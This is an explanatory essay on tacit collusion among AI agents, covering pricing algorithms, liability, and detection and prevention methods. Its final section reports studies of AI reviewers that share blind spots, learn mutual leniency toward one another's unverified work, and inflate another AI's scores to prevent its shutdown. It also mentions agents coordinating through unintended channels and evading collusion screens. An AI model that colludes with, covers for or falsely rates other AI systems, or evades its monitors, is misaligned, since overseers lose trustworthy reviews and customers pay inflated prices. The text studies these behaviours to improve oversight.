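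The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the booksellers' customers couldn't use it to recover their $6 a book. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Someone who loses money because of AI agents therefore has to rely on competition law or on national rules about fault, which vary by country.

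### Why damages deter little if the harm is catastrophic

Liability is meant to prevent harm as well as pay for it. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, but this works only if the company can afford to pay.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agents will help cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If it could remove the risk by spending $50 million a year, the precaution would prevent expected harm worth twenty times its cost, but the developer would lose money by taking it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

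Splitting liability among many developers doesn't fix this, because even twenty such companies together could pay only a fifth of the damage. If AI systems took control from humans, as Yudkowsky fears, there would also be no working court in which to sue, so the threat of damages wouldn't deter a developer that expected this outcome.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger harm. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or shut down the courts. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand precautions.

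Courts can add damages for the risk of a larger disaster only if smaller accidents happen first and people recognise them as warnings. An agent that waits until an alliance is sure to succeed may not cause any such accidents. Agents that collude without messages also leave little evidence linking a small incident to a larger danger, so a blackout caused by twenty battery agents might look like bad luck.

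The nuclear industry offers another model. US law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund if any reactor in the country has a serious accident. Each operator could owe more than $150 million per reactor for someone else's mistake, which gives it a reason to care about safety at other companies. With a similar fund for AI developers, victims wouldn't have to work out which agent did what. But compensation would still be limited to what the industry can pay. The nuclear fund also works alongside licences and inspections that apply before a reactor starts up.

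## How can collusion without communication be detected and prevented?

Investigators usually prove a cartel exists from emails, meeting notes or a member's testimony. Agents that collude tacitly leave no such evidence. High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because they can also come from higher wholesale costs, a popular product or a program that optimises badly. How much more an overseer can learn depends on whether they have access to market data, a seller's records or the running software.

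### Patterns in market prices

An overseer with only market data can run a screen, a statistical check that picks out suspicious markets for closer study. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the screens that authorities use against human cartels. Electricity regulators check for sudden breaks in how generators bid, prices that bunch closer together, and several generators holding back capacity at once. In public procurement, where firms bid for government contracts, researchers study how bids are spread and whether firms seem to take turns winning. Machine-learning models trained on past cartel cases can tell collusive tenders from competitive ones, sometimes even in a country they weren't trained on.

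Those models learned from human cartels that authorities had caught, and software may collude differently. Most pairs of programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues charged different prices or kept cycling, so a screen for steady, identical prices would miss them. A screen for sudden changes would miss programs that trained together in advance and charged high prices from their first day.

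Screens can also raise false alarms. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training data or designs can behave alike without coordinating, and that in new uses of AI nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. An authority can therefore use a screen to decide where to investigate, but not as proof of collusion.

### The regret test

An overseer can use a seller's own records to check whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) bases a test on these missed earnings, which computer scientists call regret.

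In one example, two sellers make products that cost 10 and 20 cents. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 100 cents, and buys the better deal or nothing. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents, but the sellers would earn more by charging about 60 and 66 cents.

If they do, the first seller sells to 34 percent of buyers and makes 50 cents per sale, or 17.1 cents per buyer in the market. If it had charged 52 cents, it would have sold to 42 percent of buyers and made 17.7 cents per buyer. Its regret is therefore 0.6 cents per buyer. At the competitive prices, its regret would be almost zero.

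This calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so it leaves out any price war that a cut might have started. A seller that keeps its price high only because it fears retaliation will have regret, and so will one that never noticed it could gain by undercutting. The overseer doesn't have to work out which kind of seller it is.

The test uses a version called calibrated regret:

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\big]$$

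Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that a price $p$ would have earned in that round. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price the seller used with another, such as 52 cents whenever it charged 60. A seller that is still learning will have some regret, but that regret should shrink toward zero over time.

Replacing each price separately matters when a seller has private information. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. It earns 17.8 cents per buyer, slightly more than any single price would have earned, so a comparison with single prices would find no sign of collusion. But it would have earned 19.7 cents per buyer if it had charged 52 cents whenever it charged 66.

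A seller's records show only what it sold at the prices it charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the overseer uses the program's random experiments. If the program charges 52 cents in one round out of twenty, each sale in those rounds counts twenty times. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended the test to sellers that never try some prices. For those prices, the overseer assumes the demand that would make the seller's regret highest, so missing data count against the seller.

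The test may need a great deal of data. With 19 possible prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, and a threshold of 0.6 cents, Hartline and colleagues' formula gives a requirement of more than a trillion rounds for 95 percent confidence. That figure covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough, and their own simulation ran for a million. They still consider the test best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

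A seller that passes has priced close to its best reply during the period tested. If every seller in a market passes, their prices are close to a competitive equilibrium. But the result applies only to the run tested. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the competitive one runs.

The test's biggest weakness is that the overseer may not know the seller's costs, so a seller passes if its regret is low at even one plausible cost. A price of 60 cents is too high for a seller whose product costs 10 cents, but it is the best price if the product costs 26. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learners mostly settled on 60 and 65 cents. The first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents at its true cost of 10 cents, but only 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30. With a threshold of 0.6 cents, it would pass if the overseer considered a cost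 of 30 cents plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and perhaps requiring outside pricing software to log the cost it was given.

A seller can also fail the test without having colluded, because it prices badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are widely available. The result is harder to accept in the earlier example, where one seller reprices weekly and its rival reprices hourly. The slow seller, which charges more because it expects the fast one to follow, could fail. The fast one would pass, even though its software is the reason both prices are high. A shopkeeper who doesn't cut a price because the shop across the road would match the cut could also fail, although this behaviour is lawful and common.

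### Tests on the running software

To find out why a price is high, an overseer has to intervene. It can force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others punish the cut. Most untrained language models didn't when tested this way. The overseer can also give agents new partners, which broke up collusion among Q-learners. Forcing a cut requires control of a seller's price and, for language models, a copy of the whole market, including the agents' notes. Giving agents new partners requires software from several competing firms in one place. Experiments in a live market would also cost the firms money.

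An authority could run the software in a simulated market instead. Hartline and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a pricing program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and the real market may produce some that the testers didn't expect. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the company's cars reduced emissions only during official tests. A capable agent could also behave differently if it recognised a test. Reading a neural network's code doesn't solve the problem, since it reveals little about what the network will do.

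Even a correct result may soon be out of date. The re-paired Q-learners rebuilt most of their collusion when they continued learning, and a program can learn from the forced price cut itself. If the overseer switches learning off, the result applies only to a frozen copy. For a language-model agent, a new model version or a few edited sentences in the prompt may invalidate the test.

### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

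A marketplace can make collusion harder without first proving that anyone is colluding. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules for deciding which sellers customers see.

Under the simpler rule, the marketplace shows only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers. If sellers compete, this drives the price down to cost. In the model, customers then gain as long as they still see more than about 37 percent of the products. If sellers continue to collude, customers are worse off because prices fall too little to make up for the smaller selection.

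The second rule also takes past prices into account. The cheapest seller becomes the only one on display, and it keeps that place as long as it doesn't raise its price and nobody undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is $3 and neither bookseller has the place yet. If both plan to open at $18 but one charges $17 instead, it gets all the customers, and the other can't win them over later without charging less than $14. The rule therefore makes undercutting a collusive price profitable for longer and makes punishing it more expensive.

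In simulations with Q-learners, the simpler rule sometimes increased the benefit to customers by more than 35 percent and sometimes harmed them. The second rule lowered prices much further, sometimes increasing the benefit to customers by more than 75 percent. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in the published version of *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, explain that the second rule stops the programs from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits.

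The second rule also has drawbacks. Customers see only one product, and a seller whose wholesale costs rise may lose its place if it passes them on. A supplement by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) shows that the marketplace can display several sellers and still push prices down to cost if there are enough sellers in total. But in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used, the supplement's condition for displaying even two sellers would require almost 6,000 in total. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer sellers might be enough.

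A marketplace may not want to adopt either rule. If it takes a percentage of sales revenue and the products cost little to supply, lower prices reduce its income. The rules also don't help where no marketplace controls what customers see, as with petrol stations along a road.

### Seeing less and repricing more slowly

Agents can't react to prices they don't see. In a sealed-bid auction, each firm submits one secret bid, so a member of a cartel can underbid the others before they can respond. Idowu and colleagues suggest similarly limiting what AI agents can see, such as by reporting competitors' actions only as averages or after a delay. The European Commission took a related step in container shipping, where it made companies stop announcing price increases they hadn't committed to.

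Slowing rivals' responses does little to change a patient firm's incentives. In the logit market, with both sellers at the monopoly price, a firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year would gain by undercutting only if its rival took about 19 years to respond. Limiting sellers to one price change a day wouldn't make undercutting worthwhile. It could still make collusion harder for programs to learn by giving them fewer rounds of experience, and it would stop sellers from matching price cuts within minutes.

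Banning every flow of information between algorithms could backfire. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, a good learner can't avoid generating useful information about what others are doing.

Their proof starts from a simple case. A player faces one situation for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half:

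| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0 on average. But a player with no calibrated regret must choose action 1 throughout the first half and switch to action 2 by the middle of the second half, so it averages at least 0.25. Its choices now carry information about which situation it is in. In the full proof, another learner's behaviour creates the two situations.

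Hartline and colleagues conclude that a complete ban would rule out algorithms that markets need to reach competitive prices. They recommend judging outcomes instead, and protecting firms from liability if their algorithms pass a statistical test. Their games are worst cases, though, so the theorem doesn't show that hiding rivals' prices would do harm in an ordinary market. They also apply the argument to the new laws in California and New York, but those laws mainly target shared pricing tools and don't ban all learning from rivals' behaviour.

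### Training programs not to retaliate

Developers could also change how the agents learn. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) combines two such changes in a method called CURB.

The first is a penalty for reacting to a rival's price cut. The method compares how often a program chooses each price after its rival has charged a relatively low price and after it has charged a high one:

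$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\big|P(p\mid\text{rival low})-P(p\mid\text{rival high})\big|$$

Suppose a program charges a high price 90 percent of the time after its rival charges a high price, and 20 percent of the time after its rival charges a low one. The rest of the time, it charges one particular low price. Then $d$ is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The penalty lowers the program's reward by $\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the program loses 0.14 in each round, or 14 percent of a seller's monopoly profit.

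The penalty alone might leave both programs charging the monopoly price whatever the other does. So every 100 rounds, the method teaches the program that undercutting is profitable by adding five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the profit-based collusion index was 0.88 without the method. With a penalty strength of 0.2, it fell to 0.003, and both prices were almost exactly competitive. A strength of 0.05 made little difference. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. With three sellers, a strength of 0.5 brought the index close to zero. The method also worked on sellers that chose quantities instead of prices, where it did better than hiding rivals' exact output, and it substantially reduced collusion between small neural networks.

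When the researchers trained the programs with the penalty alone and then forced one to cut its price, its rival no longer followed. They also trained programs under each of the two marketplace rules and then tested them without the rule. The index stayed low, at 0.07 for the simpler rule and 0.04 for the other.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty stops two programs from settling on collusion that depends on punishment. In this market, the proof requires a penalty strength of at least about 1, but the experiments used 0.5 at most, so the proof doesn't explain the experiments' success. It also covers only two programs and doesn't guarantee competitive prices. If prices are high because the programs learned badly, as often seems to be the case, there may be no retaliation to penalise.

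The method takes away the sellers' extra profit, so a firm would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily. It also penalises sellers for lowering a price somewhat when a rival becomes cheaper, which is an ordinary competitive response. Established sellers might therefore be slower to match the prices of a cheap newcomer.

### Can measures against human cartels work on software?

Authorities fine colluding firms, offer leniency to those that confess, monitor markets and change market rules. Some of these measures rely on people wanting to avoid punishment, while others change the market and don't depend on what the colluders are like.

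Fines deter people who expect to pay them, but a learning program responds to a penalty only if the penalty reduces its reward during training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which a penalty on above-average prices brought collusion between two Q-learning platforms close to zero. A fine imposed after training has ended doesn't change how the program sets prices, but it gives the firm a reason to replace the program.

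A marketplace could ban AI models that collude, much as the World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years for collusion and fraud. The ban would have to cover the model's developer, who could otherwise easily evade it by changing 1 percent of the model's parameters and entering it again under a new name.

Leniency depends even more on the colluder's motives. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel, but MAN, a member that had reported it, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Leniency works because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI agent may have no internal state that amounts to knowing it is colluding, as Idowu and colleagues point out, so it may have nothing to confess.

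Leniency can reward an action instead. Banerjee proposes guaranteeing an income to the first seller to cut its price in a collusive market, but only if the others cut their prices to punish it. In theory, sellers then race to cut first, competition returns at once, and nobody has to pay the guarantee.

A Q-learner repeats actions that earned a high reward, so this rule could draw it away from collusion. However, it learns only from rewards it has received, so someone would have to pay the guarantee during training, or at least simulate the payment. A language-model agent can read the offer, but if it is instructed to maximise its owner's profit, the offer is really an incentive for the owner. The owner would then decide whether to confess in return for immunity, but would first have to discover the collusion. Agents might also learn to take turns cutting prices and collecting the money.

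AI agents are easier to monitor than human cartels in one respect, because a system can log every price, prompt and observation, while human cartels try to leave no records. But if an agent loses reward whenever a collusion screen flags it, it may learn to keep colluding without being flagged, for example by adding random variation to its prices. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits for this reason.

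Of the ways to prevent collusion, changing the market depends least on what the agents want or understand. Until 2012, France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans that would have competed with their own expensive ones. When Free Mobile entered the market, they launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. A new competitor would make collusion less profitable for software too. Regularly replacing agents might also help, although agents built on the same language model may coordinate with their replacements more easily than Q-learners do.

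The same measures can hinder useful cooperation. Self-driving cars should react to one another, and delivery robots that share a warehouse may need to exchange messages. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when everyone would benefit. A designer who uses CURB can limit the penalty to harmful coordination by choosing which actions count as cheating, but must know in advance which coordination is harmful.

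Collusion is easier to detect in a market, where economists can estimate the competitive price and what buyers lose when sellers charge more. There may be no such benchmark for AI systems that might work together against people in other ways. An overseer could use the regret test only if it knew what each system was trying to gain. Even without knowing the systems' goals, it could still limit what they observe and vary which ones work together.

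## Can AI systems be relied on to check each other?

AI systems often oversee other AI systems, because people can't read everything that AI agents produce. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 also wrote a review of the company's report on the risks of its models, and Anthropic published the review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

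A pricing cartel costs customers money, but if AI reviewers let harmful work through, people lose the check they rely on to notice other problems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues write in *Loss of Oversight* that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents. AI reviewers can help with this only if they don't favour the systems they review.

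Review can fail without any coordination when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Two systems that check each other may also learn to be lenient because both gain from it, which is a form of tacit collusion, or they may arrange it by exchanging messages. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents coordinated through channels that nobody had intended them to use. This coordination wasn't tacit, because the agents were exchanging messages.

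### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Suppose two AI reviewers check 10,000 faulty pieces of code, and each misses 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of the faulty pieces, or 100, will get past both reviewers.

Researchers measure how far two models' mistakes overlap with a quantity called error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

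Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which the two are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their mistakes were independent. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they always fail together.

For our two reviewers, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If $k$ is 0.5, they agree in 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 of the cases, or 91 percent. In the other 9 percent, one catches the fault and the other misses it. Each reviewer misses 10 percent of the faults, 4.5 percent alone and 5.5 percent along with the other reviewer. So 550 faults get past both, instead of 100.

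*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. In the study, nine models without access to an answer key judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions.

The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent to the smaller Qwen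 model's 41 percent.

An AI judge can approve another model's wrong answer without favouring that model, because it may believe the same wrong answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time.

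In both studies, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found this trend across 130 models, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it. The questions were multiple-choice and the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current agents reviewing long pieces of work.

If it does hold, better reviewers will still miss less in total, but adding a second one will help less. Suppose each reviewer misses 1 percent of the faults, and $k$ has risen to 0.8. About 0.8 percent of the faults then get past both reviewers. That is far better than 5.5 percent, but the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first one missed.

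### Leniency that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a game designed by other researchers to study pairs of agents that repeatedly check each other's work. In each round, each agent examines a piece of code and decides whether it has a bug. The two exchange short messages about their evidence, then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

Two agents judge each other's work, and a rule allows each to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, the record of everything the partner did. But the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Each agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. The work is usually sound, so both usually earn more if they ignore the rule and accept.

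Cahyono tested GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents right after the second round in which both accepted, then restarted each pair from that point with one thing changed, usually for five more rounds. The table gives the share of those additional rounds in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
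|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
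| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted. The agents therefore needed the reward to start being lenient, but not to continue. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, both agents accepted in 72 percent of the first five rounds after the reward stopped and 72 percent of the next five, so the leniency didn't fade over the ten rounds tested.

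When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73 percent of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. Within five rounds, the agents reached mutual acceptance in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always reached it, even when both agents were new.

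These pairs could talk, and nine of the 45 began by explicitly agreeing to accept each other's work. The other 36 are closer to tacit collusion, because their messages contained evidence about the code but no such agreement.

It is less clear that the agents were doing each other favours. An agent that was lenient only in return for leniency should have stopped accepting its new partner's work once that partner kept rejecting its own. Two of the three models accepted less often with a new partner, but none came close to stopping. In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, no agent lied to an auditor to save its partner from a penalty, and when a partner admitted that its work might be wrong, agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. Cahyono concludes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and considers this a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could follow. However,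 the agents kept doing this after the reason for it had gone, which is worrying.

The rates may also overstate how persistent such habits are, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already become lenient within ten rounds. Five GPT-6-Luna pairs given database searches instead of code checks almost entirely stopped accepting each other's work when told that the reward had ended.

Reviewers can be lenient without any reward. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight leading models in scenarios where doing a task faithfully would get another AI shut down. Some inflated the other AI's scores to keep it running, although nobody had asked them to protect it. All eight models protected other AIs in some way, and more so if the other AI had been cooperative in the past. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, points out that companies already use AI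 agents to manage and assess other agents, and that those assessments may be unreliable if a low score means a shutdown.

The models may protect another AI in this way because they are reluctant to cause a bad outcome for anyone they have worked with, rather than out of loyalty to other AI systems. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models it tested protected the human about as much as the AI. The scores are wrong either way, but the behavior is weak evidence that AI systems side with each other against people.

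### Reviewers from different model families

Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, and ideally come from a different family. Drexler makes a similar case for using diverse systems to prevent collusion.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by one AI model with review by two. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have found about 96.

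The advantage of mixing models may be smaller than it looks. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a different developer did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The automatic scoring may also have missed some errors that Claude found, because it compared keywords and the errors were described in Korean, while Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

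Adding more families doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2$$

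The same formula would never give more than about 2.6 votes, however many judges the panel had. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member.

Kohli counted the answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and models' errors might overlap less when they look for definite faults. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, including when it used each company's more capable models.

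Mixing model families also did little to stop agents from learning to be lenient with each other in Cahyono's experiment. When a newcomer from a different family replaced one of the agents and the reward continued, mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. How quickly the newcomer learned to accept mattered more than whether it was the same model as its partner. DeepSeek learned so readily that mutual acceptance returned faster with a DeepSeek newcomer than with a newcomer of the remaining agent's own model.

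An overseer would therefore do better to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, and how lenient each model is, than to rely on who developed them.

### Reviewers that share no memory

A reviewer with no memory of past reviews can't return favours. After the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memory ended mutual acceptance in every pair. When Cahyono removed only the agents' past messages, only their private notes or only the reasons for their verdicts, mutual acceptance continued in eight of nine tests across the three models.

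Mutual acceptance among GPT-6-Luna agents depended on their memory of being rewarded. When the agents could remember only their last five rounds, mutual acceptance disappeared as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory. This suggests that overseers should inspect and reset the whole record, although a reset also erases any useful knowledge the agents have built up about their work.

There is good evidence that a model should not review its own work within the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions. The models rated the same action higher when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In a new conversation, they rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the code in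 the same turn. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias comes mainly from the conversation.

However, a fresh conversation can't remove blind spots that come from training. In Song's experiment, Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had written the work, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Wiping memory doesn't stop leniency for long either if the reward that produced it remains, as the DeepSeek pairs showed.

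### Rewards that don't favour acceptance

Such a reward is harder to design than it sounds. The agents in Cahyono's experiment earned points for correct verdicts, but a reviewer that can't check the work can still be right most of the time by accepting everything, if most of it is correct.

Suppose 90 percent of the work is sound and the reviewer can't tell which. If each correct verdict earns 10 points, accepting everything earns an average of 9 points per review and rejecting everything earns 1. If the reviewer also loses $L$ points for accepting faulty work, accepting everything earns $9-0.1L$, which is less than 1 only if $L$ is above 80. The penalty has to be this large because faults are rare, but it would also make reviewers reject a lot of good work unless they had enough evidence to tell good work from faulty work.

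The better solution in Cahyono's experiment was to let agents send their complete logs as evidence. Cahyono then gave previously lenient agents work with planted faults. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted none of 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. This worked without anyone having to detect the leniency first. The solution was easy here because the experiment itself had kept agents from sending complete logs. In a real company, the reason for the leniency may be much harder to find.

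Adding another AI reviewer to watch for leniency is less promising. Anderson argues that as long as training rewards the unwanted behaviour, the models will still be under pressure to produce it and might even collude against the new reviewer.

An overseer can also use planted faults to test whether a reviewer is lenient, much as a forced price cut can show whether sellers punish undercutting. The overseer doesn't need to know either system's goals, but someone has to create the faults and know that they are faults. For work far beyond human ability, people may be able to plant only faults they would have caught themselves, and a reviewer that catches all of those could still miss or excuse important faults that people can't detect.
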